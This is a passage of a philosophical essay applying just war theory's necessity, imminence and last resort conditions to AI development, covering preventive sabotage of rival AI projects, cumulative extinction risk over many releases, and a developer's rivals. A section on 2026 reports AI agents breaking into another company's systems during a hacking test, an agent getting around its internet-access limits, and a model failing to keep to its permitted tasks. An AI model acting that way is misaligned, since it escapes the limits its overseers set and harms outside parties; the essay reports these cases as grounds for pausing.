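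Nelda Lane's case is harder for Ferzan. Lane had left her husband, and he had told both her and friends that he would track her down and kill her and their daughter. She drove to the house and shot him while he slept. She wasn't a captive, so Ferzan's account seems to require her to wait for an attack that she had good reason to expect. If McMahan is right about intention, her husband was already liable. But she would still have had to show that hiding or seeking protection was too unlikely to save her. Ferzan cites evidence that abusers are most dangerous when their partners leave, which would support that claim.

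Ferzan also objects that a necessity test allows an unfair trade of probabilities. Suppose there is now a 30 per cent chance that a man will try to kill a woman, and a 70 per cent chance that she can stop him if she acts now. Later, the two figures will be reversed. If she may act whenever her chances of stopping him are best, she may attack him now, even though he will probably never attack her.

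This is a problem only if the test counts both lives equally. On the weights used before, attacking now averts 21 units of expected harm (0.3 × 0.7 × 100). But if stopping him means killing him, there is a 49 per cent chance that she will kill a man who would never have attacked her. His death would count for 500 units, like a bystander's, so the expected harm is at least 245. Even if her method were certain to work, killing him would be better than doing nothing only if she were about 88 per cent sure that he would attack. Doubt about the attack therefore rules out most preventive killing, without a separate rule about imminence.

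The two sides still disagree about people who will almost certainly attack but haven't started. If such a person isn't liable, his death counts for 500 units instead of 30, and killing him is justified only as the lesser evil. It would then be permissible to kill Katz's would-be terrorist to save ten people but not to save four. Katz doubts that the law allows killing him even to save ten. Ferzan accepts that extreme necessity might override a person's rights, but she would set a very high threshold and wouldn't call it self-defence.

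A government might also try to make a threat imminent by sending an agent to goad the would-be terrorist into attacking and then kill him when he does. Katz thinks this is easier to defend than it looks. A woman who begins a relationship with a man she knows has abused others keeps her right to defend herself, so force isn't unnecessary just because the defender could have avoided the situation long ago. But unlike the agent, she doesn't want an attack. Ferzan's later view seems better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is that someone who unjustifiably provokes an attack may not defend himself against the response he predicted.

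### Small risks that add up

The claim that we need AI to prevent pandemics or asteroid impacts doesn't depend on whether an attacker can be liable before a threat is imminent, because the people whom AI endangers aren't liable, however close the danger is. Imminence still matters as evidence of necessity. Most of the dangers that AI might reduce are not about to strike, so we usually have time to look for safer ways to deal with them.

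One reply is that a small yearly risk becomes a large one if we wait long enough. If the risk is *r* each year, the chance of disaster within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Yearly risk | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1.1% | 10% | 67% | Over 99.9% |

This is a good argument for dealing with the danger eventually, but a weak one for accepting a large risk to deal with it now. Waiting ten years exposes people to the danger for ten years, not a thousand, because they can reconsider at the end of that time.

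In the earlier example, AI built today has a 10 per cent chance of destroying us, and the other dangers have a 0.2 per cent chance each year. Waiting ten years adds about two percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if the AI's risk falls below about 8.2 per cent in that time. Even if the AI became no safer, waiting would be slightly better than building it now if it gave us a one-in-five chance of finding a harmless way to end the other dangers.

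The argument for acting immediately is strong when the yearly risk from other dangers is high. If a year of research cuts the AI's risk from 10 per cent to 9, we should build it now only if the other dangers exceed about 1.1 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century would be about two in three. Aaronson's estimate of much more than 2 per cent this century could be well below that.

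Some distant threats require early action. If an asteroid will hit the Earth in thirty years and a device to deflect it takes twenty-five years to build, we have five years to decide. Like Robinson's captive, we should ask when our last good chance will pass. But we can usually still build AI later if we wait, unless we enter a pause that nobody can end. Climate change does get worse with every year of emissions, which is a reason to start early with the measures we already have.

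The calculations also assume that AI endangers us only once, when we build it. If people could still misuse it or lose control of it later, it would pose a risk every year. If that risk were 0.2 per cent a year, it would be as large as the one AI had removed.

### Acting early against a rival's AI

Others propose threatening force against dangerous AI projects before they succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under it, a state that tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence first would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and staying competitive.

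In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney explains that the sabotage might range from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres and their power supply. The argument is partly a prediction that great powers would fear for their survival and act on that fear. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), says that capable states would probably threaten preemptive sabotage of any project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that they would be justified.

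"Imminent" and "preemptive" are also misleading here, because a rival may be about to possess superintelligence without being about to attack. Ferzan makes the same distinction about North Korea, whose nuclear weapons give it the power to attack but don't mean that an attack is imminent. Bombing a data centre to stop a rival from gaining superintelligence would be preventive, like the attack on Osirak.

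Lawfare's introduction to an interview with Hendrycks mentions two dangers that sabotage might avert: domination by one state and a catastrophic loss of control. They raise different moral questions, because domination depends on what the rival later chooses to do. Its leaders may not intend to dominate anyone, or may be building AI only because they fear domination themselves. If two states are each permitted to strike because the other might one day dominate it, they are in the same position as Katz's husband and wife, who can't both be in the right.

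Loss of control can happen without anyone making a hostile choice. Someone who starts a system that might kill everyone is already imposing that risk on others, like a man running an unsafe reactor next to a town. If he knows the danger, McMahan's account would probably make him liable to some force to stop him. This argument is a much better basis for early action, but it covers only projects that really are that dangerous. It would also apply to a reckless project in the saboteur's own country, and it wouldn't make the people who live near the data centre liable.

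A preventive strike must also be better than the alternatives, including slower ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build AI that matches the best humans in every kind of thinking. They think it is especially likely if a state can't credibly promise not to use such AI to dominate others. Inspections and agreements that make this promise credible may therefore be an alternative to a strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international cooperation, and say that carefully designed deterrence might also help.

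The value of sabotage depends on how long it delays the project and what people do with the time. Suppose a strike delays a rival by a year, and safety research during that year cuts the AI's risk from 10 per cent to 9. If the strike has more than a 1 per cent chance of starting an equally deadly war, it adds more risk than it removes. Covert damage to computers would usually do less harm than a missile, so it would be easier to justify, just as the New York police could stop the robbers before they had attempted anything. But the rival might not see the damage as minor.

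Critics also doubt that a state could tell how close its rival was to superintelligence. The weapons that Iraq turned out not to have show how badly a government can misjudge a rival's secret programme. On the weights used above, a defender had to be about 88 per cent sure of an attack before killing to prevent it. States could act on weaker evidence if sabotage harmed only machines, or if billions of lives were at stake, but they should also count, in the same way, the lives that a mistaken strike would endanger.

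Supporters can reply that successful deterrence harms nobody, because the threat of sabotage persuades states not to bid for dominance. This is the best argument for the proposal, and it makes deterrence much easier to defend than a policy of striking first. But the threat works only if rivals believe it, so states must prepare to carry it out, and a false alarm could then lead to a real attack. A state's claim of necessity would be especially weak if its own race for superintelligence had driven its rival to race, because it could have reduced the danger by slowing down.

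## What does last resort add?

In just war theory, the last resort condition forbids a state to go to war while an acceptable alternative remains. Hurka reads it as simply the necessity condition applied to the decision to fight, which doesn't require war to come after everything else in time. The name "last resort" suggests a reading that does. The two readings differ over alternatives that nobody has tried.

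### Always something else to do

Taken literally, last resort requires a state to try every peaceful means before it fights. Eamon Aloyo calls this the strict account in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*.

Five weeks before the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, Michael Walzer argued in The New York Review of Books that nobody ever reaches the last resort, because a government can always do something else or do the same thing again. He kept the phrase as a warning to look hard for alternatives, since wars regularly bring horrors that nobody predicted. He thought Iraq's opponents still had alternatives, and that this was the best argument against invading. After the war began, Walzer still called it unjust, but he also complained that the French had used the idea of a last resort as an excuse for postponing force indefinitely.

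A state might try to meet the strict condition by going through the alternatives within a few hours, offering talks, imposing sanctions on the enemy's leaders and then cutting off all trade. But most of these measures need time to work, so the state would only be pretending to try them.

The strict account also requires states to try measures that can't work. In an earlier version of his article, *The Last of Last Resort* (2014), Aloyo imagines a world of 26 states. State A is committing crimes against humanity with help from state B, and the only sanctions the others can enforce are against states C to Z. On the strict account, they must impose those sanctions before using force against A, although punishing uninvolved countries wouldn't help A's victims.

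### Counting only promising alternatives

On the comparative reading, an untried alternative rules out war only if it is promising enough. A state may dismiss a hopeless measure without trying it, but may not dismiss a promising one out of impatience.

Uniacke defends a version of this reading. She argues that last resort has the same structure as the necessity condition in self-defence, because both ask whether some less harmful means would achieve the legitimate aim. Steinhoff objects that war differs from individual self-defence and that not all wars are defensive. Uniacke agrees, but replies that she claims only that the two conditions have the same structure.

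Her case of the driver with an expired licence illustrates the problem of timing well. Suppose the driver has called an ambulance for the injured man, and it hasn't arrived. How long she should wait before driving him to hospital herself depends on how soon an ambulance is likely to come and how quickly he is getting worse. She doesn't have to be certain that none is coming. A government deciding whether to give diplomacy another month makes the same kind of judgment.

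As with the war club, Uniacke separates last resort from proportionality because the two judgments compare different things. She also argues that a separate condition is useful in practice, because it makes a government ask what the war is necessary for and consider other ways of achieving it. Without that prompt, a leader could sincerely conclude that a war would do more good than harm and never ask whether inspections would work as well. This is a good reason to keep the condition on a checklist, but it doesn't show that last resort forbids anything a full comparison of the options would allow.

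### Sanctions that kill more people than a war

Aloyo thinks we should drop the last resort condition altogether. In his main example, a country with a just cause has two equally likely ways to achieve it. A war would kill 50,000 people and economic sanctions would kill 100,000, with half of the dead innocent in each case.

The strict account requires the country to try sanctions first, and so does a more moderate account, under which a state must give every peaceful option with a reasonable chance of success a reasonable time to work. Both therefore require the country to kill 25,000 more innocent people than it needs to. If the harms of war and sanctions count equally, the comparative reading requires war instead.

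Sanctions can kill on this scale. Aloyo cites Joy Gordon's estimate that the sanctions against Iraq in the 1990s killed between 200,000 and 500,000 people, many of them children, though he notes that other researchers dispute such figures. He also cites a study by Susan Allen and David Lektzian, who found that major sanctions reduced healthy life expectancy more than twice as much as major military conflicts did. He doesn't conclude that a war against Iraq would have been better, since both policies might have been disproportionate.

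Someone could dispute Aloyo's verdict by arguing that deaths under sanctions count for less, because the target's own government helps cause them. Hurka thinks that other people's choices can affect how much a harm counts against a war. Walzer said it was fair to blame Iraq's government for its people's hardship, since it could have spent its money differently, but added that this didn't make the hardship easier to bear. In Aloyo's example, sanctions would be the better option if each death they caused counted for less than half as much as a death in the war. That is a large reduction to apply to the deaths of children when the sanctioning states can foresee them.

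The example also leaves out milder options. Walzer wanted to loosen the embargo on Iraq so that civilians could get more of what they needed, while still blocking military supplies. A country can also often try an alternative first and still go to war if it fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that going to war now would kill 25,000 innocent people, while a narrower embargo would kill 5,000 and have a 40 per cent chance of making war unnecessary. If the country tries the embargo first, the expected number of innocent deaths is 5,000 plus 60 per cent of 25,000, or 20,000, so it should try the embargo. If the enemy used the time to arm, so that a later war would kill 35,000 innocent people, the expected total would rise to 26,000, and the country should fight now.

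People may also be dying while the country waits. Aloyo imagines negotiators who have a reasonable chance of ending the Rwandan genocide of 1994, but need two weeks. The killers murdered about 800,000 people in about 100 days, so more than 100,000 would die during the talks. If an armed intervention would kill half as many, most of them killers, he thinks states should intervene without waiting for the talks to fail.

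These cases count against the literal reading, but they also show that the order in which measures are tried can matter. Trying a gentle measure first is itself an option, and often the best one when the measure takes little time or effort and its failure wouldn't make things much worse.

### Is the condition redundant?

Aloyo accepts that one account of last resort, which he takes from John Lango and others, gives the right answers. On this account, a state needn't try a peaceful measure that would be more awful than war. He objects that it is redundant, because Hurka's broad version of proportionality already requires a state to choose the least harmful way of achieving its just cause. In the 2014 paper he called this account "specious", since it doesn't require war to come last. Henry Shue also uses "last resort" without any order in time. In *Last Resort and Proportionality*, he takes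 it to mean that war must be the least evil means of resisting a great evil.

Much of this dispute is about names. Aloyo proposes choosing the policy that severely harms the fewest innocent people. This is itself close to a necessity condition, so he still compares policies but no longer calls the requirement "last resort". *A threshold account of last resort in the ethics of war* (2024), by contrast, defends last resort as essential to deciding when war is exceptionally justified.

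Walzer's point about unpredictable horrors is more substantial. Aloyo replies that we can allow for uncertainty when we estimate a war's harms and its chance of success, and that peaceful policies can have unexpected effects too. In principle this is right, because a careful comparison includes the chance that a short war will turn into a long one. But governments make these estimates themselves, often when they already want to fight. A government can easily persuade itself that sanctions would fail, but it will find it harder to ignore inspectors who are in the country and getting results. So requiring governments to try promising alternatives is useful as a rule of evidence, even if it adds nothing to a perfectly informed comparison.

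In *The Ethics of Armed Conflict*, Lango argues for a presumption against armed force, which anyone who wants to use force must overturn with clear and convincing evidence. This standard is high, but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Aloyo reports that Lango applies it to last resort by requiring such evidence that each sufficiently detailed peaceful plan would fail, be disproportionate or be substantially more awful than force.

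Lango's example of meeting the standard also comes from Rwanda. In January 1994, before the genocide began, an informant told United Nations peacekeepers that a militia had hidden weapons in the capital. He might have been lying, but he showed some of them one of the weapons stores. Their commander, Roméo Dallaire, planned to seize the weapons, but his superiors in the UN ordered him to stop. Lango thinks Dallaire had clear and convincing evidence that the militia would use the weapons in a massacre, although nobody could have been certain.

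### Have we tried to prevent pandemics?

On the strict reading, no one could ever show that we need general AI against any danger, because someone could always fund another vaccine or call another conference. So critics who object only that we haven't tried everything are asking too much. On the comparative reading, supporters have to show that the promising alternatives have had a fair trial, or that they would leave too much danger even if they were tried properly.

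Pandemics are a useful test because people already know several ways of preventing or limiting them. But we first have to ask Uniacke's question of what AI is supposed to be necessary for. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. A 2 per cent chance of killing everyone means more than ten times as many expected deaths, so preventing another pandemic like COVID-19 couldn't justify that risk on its own. AI would have to prevent a much worse pandemic, probably a deliberately engineered one, or a long series of ordinary ones.

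Three kinds of measure would help against such a pandemic, and governments have given none of them a full trial:

- Surveillance can detect an outbreak early, for example by testing sewage for viruses. The WHO, which collects reports of outbreaks from its members, cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 to $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than it had first proposed. The United States, long one of its largest funders, left in January 2026.
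- Vaccines can arrive quickly if the technology and factories are ready. In 2020, developers went from the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus to authorised vaccines in under a year. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop vaccines based on messenger RNA, which are among the fastest to adapt to a new virus. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that they didn't protect people well against respiratory infections.
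- Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Many of the largest do this voluntarily, but a customer can look for one that doesn't. In 2024, the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace this policy within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement.

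Governments have made some progress. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement, but they left the rules on sharing virus samples and the vaccines developed from them to a later annex. Countries couldn't sign the agreement until the members had adopted that annex.

This record doesn't show that the measures fail, because governments cut or postponed much of the work before anyone could see what it would achieve at full strength. Someone who defends AI by pointing to the danger of pandemics therefore can't claim that safer means have been exhausted.

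The defender can still argue that these measures wouldn't be enough. Surveillance only gives a warning, and screening does nothing about viruses that arise naturally and might not stop a determined attacker. All this may be true, but it is a claim about how much danger would remain with the known measures in place, so the defender has to estimate that remaining danger. If the measures halved the danger from pandemics, they would also halve the largest risk from AI that we could reasonably accept to remove the rest.

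Lango's presumption concerns armed force, but the reason for it applies here too, since developers would be imposing a risk of death on people who aren't liable to it. Developers should therefore have to show that the alternatives are inadequate. They can do this without running a global surveillance network themselves, by using evidence from public health, including how well past programmes worked. Their critics have a smaller task. If an alternative has to be sufficiently detailed, as Lango requires, critics have to name a measure, such as compulsory DNA screening, and give some reason to think it would work, rather than simply say that something else might turn up.

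Trying these measures first also has unusually few drawbacks. A hostile state may arm itself during negotiations, and people who want to engineer a virus may learn more while we wait. But better surveillance and screening make their task harder in the meantime, and this work would still be useful if we built general AI later. Even if an AI designed a perfect vaccine in an afternoon, people would still need to notice the outbreak, test the vaccine and have factories ready to make it.

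## Is the test applied to a whole programme or to each step in it?

If surveillance, vaccines and screening would leave too much danger, it follows at most that we need some programme of AI development. Some parts of that programme may still be unnecessary.

Just war theory applies the necessity condition both to a war and to each act within it, because a necessary war can include unnecessary acts. A country may have no acceptable alternative to fighting an invader, but its commander still acts wrongly if he shells a block of flats when snipers would do almost as well. McMahan points out that a proportionate war can also contain disproportionate acts, because other acts in the war do more good than they need to be proportionate, and this surplus makes up for the bad ones.

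### Do necessary acts make a necessary campaign?

Judging each act separately isn't enough either. In a note to *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar claims that a military campaign must be proportionate if every act in it is, but that it can be unnecessary even if every act in it is necessary.

Lazar's claim about proportionality rests on simple addition. If each act averts at least as much morally weighted harm as it inflicts, so do all the acts together. But this holds only if we count each benefit once. Suppose victory would save 50 people, and we may kill one bystander for every five people we save. Two squads each carry out a raid that would win the war by itself, and each raid kills ten bystanders. Each raid looks proportionate if we credit it with the victory, but together they kill 20 people to save 50. McMahan reports a proof by Patrick Tomlin that every act in a war can be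 proportionate even though the war isn't, when the acts together do more than is needed to win.

Lazar argues that killings can each be necessary without being necessary as a group. He imagines three people who each face a different attacker. Acting alone, each can save himself only by killing his attacker. Acting together, they could subdue all three attackers, who would be seriously injured but survive. No defender can choose this by himself. If each reasonably expects the others to act alone, each killing may be necessary, even though the group could have spared all three attackers.

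Lazar then adds a plan in which the group kills one attacker and subdues the other two. One of the defenders would injure two people if the group subdued everyone but only one under the new plan, and he would be equally useful either way. If he counts only the harm he does himself, he should favour the plan that kills someone. Lazar concludes that people who act together should judge their strategy as a whole, rather than by the harm each of them does individually.

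He counts companies, as well as states and armies, as groups that can act as agents. Each team in an AI company might take the safest option it has while the company runs a risk it could have avoided. For example, the testers may have no better option than a hurried test because the launch is a week away, and the launch managers may have no reason to delay a model that has passed its test. But the company chose the launch date, so we have to ask whether it needed to launch so soon.

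### Dividing up the options

Comparing general AI only with doing nothing leaves out every safer way of building it, so building it will look necessary whenever the other dangers are great enough. A newly noticed option can make a harmful act unnecessary, just as being able to disarm an attacker makes it unnecessary to behead her.

The table divides a programme into three parts. The invented figures are percentage points of extinction risk.

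| Part of the programme | Risk it adds | Other danger it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model and testing it securely | 1 | 0 |
| Giving it to vetted medical and security researchers | 1 | 8 |
| Releasing it to everyone | 3 | 1 |
| Whole programme | 5 | 9 |

The whole programme is better than doing nothing, because it removes nine points of risk and adds five. But the first two parts alone remove eight and add only two. Releasing the model to everyone is therefore unnecessary, and looks necessary only if someone presents the programme as a package.

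Dividing the programme too finely is also misleading. Training the model adds a point of risk and removes none, so by itself it is worse than doing nothing, just as loading a gun by itself protects nobody. We have to judge each step together with the best later steps it makes possible.

A rough rule is to treat two parts of a programme as separate options if the agent can choose one without the other. A developer can train a model without releasing it to everyone, but it can't give researchers a model it hasn't trained. The same rule helps with Lazar's open question of how to describe an act such as throwing the grenade that happened to spare the bystander. The defender could choose to throw it but couldn't choose that result, so we should judge his act by the danger such a throw usually poses.

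A developer might reply that it can't separate the parts, because it needs the income from a public release to pay for the research. If so, dropping the release means dropping the whole programme. But the developer should first consider other sources of money, such as government funding or higher fees for the researchers.

### Plans that nobody will carry out

Some options can be completed only if the agent later does its part. In an example by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he accepts, he will never write the review. *Possibilists* think he should accept, because he could then write it. *Actualists* think he should decline, because he wouldn't write it.

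McMahan describes a military case that raises a similar question. Soldiers can save 100 of their fellow citizens in an operation that will kill 20 enemy civilians as a side effect, which we assume is the most they may kill. They know that if they go, the enemy will kill ten of them unless they defend themselves in a way that kills two more civilians. McMahan argues that they may go only if they are willing to let the enemy kill the ten. If the ten counted among the people saved, the soldiers could defend themselves and still save five people for each one they killed. But the ten are in danger only because of the rescue, so the soldiers would be killing 22 people to save 100.

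A developer would face the same problem if it expected its AI to create a new danger and planned to control that danger with a more powerful AI. If the second system protected people from the first, the developer couldn't count them as extra lives saved. It would also have to include the risk from the second system when deciding whether to build the first.

The developer should also ask how likely it is to keep its own promises. If it plans to pause as soon as its systems become dangerous, but will probably give in to its investors, the plan is riskier than it sounds. Actualists are right to count this against the plan. But a developer can't dismiss a safer plan just because it expects to be too impatient to follow it, just as a man can't claim it was necessary to kill his opponent because he was too angry to walk away from the fight.

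### Past losses

If an ambush takes McMahan's soldiers by surprise, he thinks they may kill the two civilians to save ten of their own, because they now face a new choice that they must judge by its own consequences. *Proportionality and Time* (McMahan 2015) applies this reasoning to whole wars. Nobody can predict the course of a war, so a state has to keep reconsidering whether the war is proportionate. In doing so, it must decide whether to count the people it has already killed.

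Suppose a just cause is important enough to justify killing up to 1,000 innocent civilians as a side effect. The state reasonably expected to stay within this limit, but it has killed 1,000 and hasn't won. It can now win by killing another 500. On what McMahan calls the *Quota View*, it must stop, because it has already reached the limit. On the *Prospective View*, which he defends, it may continue, because only future harms count.

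McMahan supports this with a version of the trolley problem. Suppose it is permissible to kill two people to save five, but not to kill three. A woman pulls a switch to divert the trolley from the five, but an unforeseeable fault kills two people standing near the track. She repairs the switch and can now save the five by killing one more person. If a stranger had reached the repaired switch first, nobody would object that two people had already died. McMahan sees no reason to treat the woman differently.

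The danger is that a state could restart its count of losses forever. McMahan replies that a government that keeps making mistaken forecasts is almost certainly biased or incompetent, so each failure should reduce our trust in its next forecast. He accepts that past losses would make no difference if the forecasts were sound.

*Moral Sunk Costs* defends the *Discount View*, which falls between the Quota View and the Prospective View. In its main example, pulling a lever may stop a trolley that is about to kill five people. If the lever fails, the trolley kills one person on a loop of track and comes round again, and someone else takes the victim's place. The Quota View forbids a second pull even if the chance of another death is one in a thousand. The Prospective View allows another pull at even odds, however many people have already died. On the Discount View, each failure weakens the five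 people's claim to our help, because they have already had a fair chance and others have died for their sake. But their lives are still worth saving, so we always have some reason to help.

The Discount View fits the intuition that there must be a limit, but the case of the lever with even odds is less troubling than it looks. Someone who decides to pull it until it works will kill one person on average to save five, and has only a 1 in 64 chance of killing more than five. This policy seems acceptable if we judge it before the first pull.

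Past losses matter even less to necessity than to proportionality. They are the same whichever option we choose, so they cancel out when we compare the options. Past spending cancels out too, so a company that has spent billions on a model can't count that money as a reason to release it. McMahan does allow that winning a war may partly redeem the deaths of the soldiers who fought for it, but thinks this makes little difference in practice.

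### Risks that build up over many releases

If we survive a risk of extinction, there are no losses to count, so a developer that looks only at its next release could keep accepting the same risk forever. Häggström warns about this in discussing Aaronson's 2 per cent. If that risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and each new version of Claude and Gemini. After a few dozen releases, he says, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

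If each release has a separate 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, our chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Number of releases | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 34 | 50.3% |
| 35 | 49.3% |
| 100 | 13% |

This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, so that we learn nothing about the next release from surviving this one, but they may not be. Suppose the 2 per cent comes entirely from our doubt about a single question, such as whether models of a certain kind will turn against us as soon as they get the chance. If we learn the answer from the first release, the total risk stays at 2 per cent however many releases follow.

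Each release might also make later ones safer, because developers learn from it. If each release cuts the next one's risk by a tenth, the total risk never exceeds about 18 per cent. However, later models are usually more capable, so the risk might grow instead. If it rises by a tenth each time, our chance of survival falls below half after 16 releases. A record of safe releases is also weak evidence about a new model if the danger comes from an ability that earlier models lacked.

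The benefits may also build up. If each release removes more danger than it adds, then so does the whole series, as Lazar's point about proportionate acts suggests. But here too we can count each benefit only once. Suppose other dangers, such as pandemics, have a 20 per cent chance of wiping us out. Eleven releases, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so, would add about the same risk, so they would have to remove all the other danger just to break even. The developer can't justify a twelfth release by citing again the pandemics that the first eleven were supposed to prevent.

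A limit on the risk of AI development should therefore cover all the releases a developer expects to make, not just the next one. If the limit is 2 per cent and the developer expects 35 releases with independent risks, the average risk per release can be only about 0.06 per cent. Sincerely planning one release at a time does not exempt a developer that can predict it will want another afterwards. That developer is in Professor Procrastinate's position and should count the releases it will actually make. It should still reconsider before each release, since it may have learned that the remaining ones are safer or more dangerous than it thought.

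### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI had to make several such decisions in 2026. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company then stopped some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the highest cybersecurity risk level on its own scale, but said only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

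Later that month, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to the tasks it was allowed to do.

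Deciding whether the world needs advanced AI wouldn't have settled any of these questions, because someone sure that it does could still have supported every pause. Even if we optimistically assume that AI would eventually prevent all deaths, and count all deaths equally, the two-week pause in August was worthwhile if it lowered the chance that AI would kill everyone by more than 0.03 percentage points, which equals about 2.4 million expected deaths.

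OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities without withholding the whole model, which shows that developers can separate parts of a release.

Deciding that a model is too dangerous to release doesn't settle whether the model is necessary. If OpenAI makes GPT-6.1 Astra safer and reconsiders releasing it, it will also have to ask what the new model would add. The alternative will then be a world where people already have GPT-6 Astra, not one without advanced AI. If the older model could prevent a pandemic or cyberattack equally well, preventing it is no reason to accept the newer model's extra risk.

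## Whose alternatives count, one developer's or everyone's?

A developer with a capable model already in use might argue that it has to release the next one because otherwise a rival will release something more dangerous. Developers have used a similar argument to defend building advanced AI at all. Whether the argument works depends partly on whether the necessity condition covers only the options open to one developer or also those open to developers acting together.

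### Three defenders who could cooperate

In Lazar's Multiple Threats case, each of three defenders, acting alone, can survive only by killing an attacker, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. Each killing may therefore be necessary for the defender who does it but unnecessary for the group, according to the analysis in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*.

Each defender can still ask the others to cooperate, and what he may do after that depends on what he has reason to expect from them. Suppose A and B have good evidence that all three will act together, but C has none. C might be justified in killing his attacker, while A and B might not be.

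Even if all three reasonably expect the others to shoot, Lazar thinks they act wrongly as a group by shooting, and infers that they have a duty to coordinate. He thinks this duty is weaker for people who don't form a group. People act as a group when each intends that they achieve something together, and does his part because he expects the others to do theirs. Armies fighting a campaign do this, but competing AI companies don't. A developer could therefore borrow a reply that Lazar imagines his opponents making, which is that if each company has done the best it could, the extra danger from their race is an unfortunate side effect that is nobody's fault.

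This reply is too quick. Three strangers under attack in the same street ought to call out to one another if there is time. A government also has an option that each developer lacks, because it can require every developer in its territory to slow down.

### A pedestrian and a rescuer

Eggert (2024), in *Necessity and Other-Defence*, argues that the necessity condition can make one person's permission to inflict defensive harm depend on other people's options, even if the people involved don't form a group. *Agent-centred necessity* requires each person to choose the least harmful option available to her. *Target-centred necessity* requires that the target suffer no more harm than the least anyone could inflict to stop the threat.

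Suppose X can stop an attack by inflicting either ten or five units of harm, and Y can stop the same attack by inflicting three or four. Agent-centred necessity permits X to inflict five units and Y to inflict three, but doesn't determine which of them should act. Target-centred necessity permits only three units, so X should leave the defence to Y.

Eggert favours the target-centred view and supports it with Conscientious Driver II, which adds a rescuer to McMahan's case of the careful driver. The pedestrian can save himself only by blowing up the car with a grenade, which would kill the driver. The rescuer will press a button that releases spikes onto the road, which will stop the car and only injure the driver. On the agent-centred view, the pedestrian may use the grenade because he has no less harmful option of his own, but on the target-centred view he may not, because the rescuer will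 save him without killing the driver.

The target-centred answer seems right. McMahan argues that the driver is liable because someone has to bear a harm and she is slightly more responsible for the danger, not because she deserves to suffer. Eggert adds that a defender's options often depend on luck, such as whether he has a weapon. If the defender's luck can determine which harms are necessary, there is no good reason to ignore the rescuer's.

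Someone might object that it is valuable for victims to defend themselves rather than rely on others. Eggert replies that affirming one's honour is a further aim of the defence, so it bears on proportionality but doesn't make a more harmful way of stopping the attack necessary. The same reply applies to a government that wants its own country to build advanced AI as a matter of pride.

Target-centred necessity only compares ways of achieving the same aim. In another case, two villains are about to drop two victims into a crocodile swamp. A rescuer can save one victim by killing a villain, or save the other by breaking a villain's finger. Eggert thinks she may toss a coin, to give each victim an equal chance. Kieran Oberman would describe her aim more broadly, as saving a life, which makes the killing unnecessary. The restriction to the same aim matters when developers want different things,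 because a safer project run by a would-be dictator isn't simply a less harmful way of achieving other developers' aims.

Uncertainty is a more important limit. If the pedestrian can't know that the rescuer will press the button, he is permitted to throw the grenade, even though it is in fact unnecessary. Eggert expects defenders to be in this position often. But the pedestrian may have a duty to reduce his uncertainty, for example by shouting to get the rescuer to act, unless this would be unreasonably burdensome. Eggert applies the point to war. Suppose country A could stop an aggressor only by an attack that would kill many innocent people, while country B could stop it by diplomatic pressure. If A could persuade B to act, A's attack may be unnecessary.

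### If we do not build it

Anthropic makes the argument about rivals in the constitution it publishes for its Claude models. It calls its strategy "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, attributes similar reasoning to other companies' leaders. Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has presented AI led by the United States as a hedge against authoritarian alternatives.

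The argument is strongest when the developer is safer than its rival and can't stop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a less careful rival will build general AI with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if a careful developer stays out. If the careful developer competes, it has an even chance of finishing first. Both will hurry, so the careful developer's system will carry a 5 per cent risk and the rival's 12 per cent. We assume that only the first system matters.

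| Option | Who can choose it | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | The careful developer | 10% |
| Compete | The careful developer | 8.5% |
| Both slow down | Only the two together | 3% |

Competing is the better of the careful developer's own options, and it makes everyone slightly safer. The developer can therefore reasonably claim that competing is necessary for it, although the two developers together don't need to race. This claim depends on how much its entry hurries its rival. If competition raised the rival's risk above 15 per cent instead of to 12, staying out would be safer.

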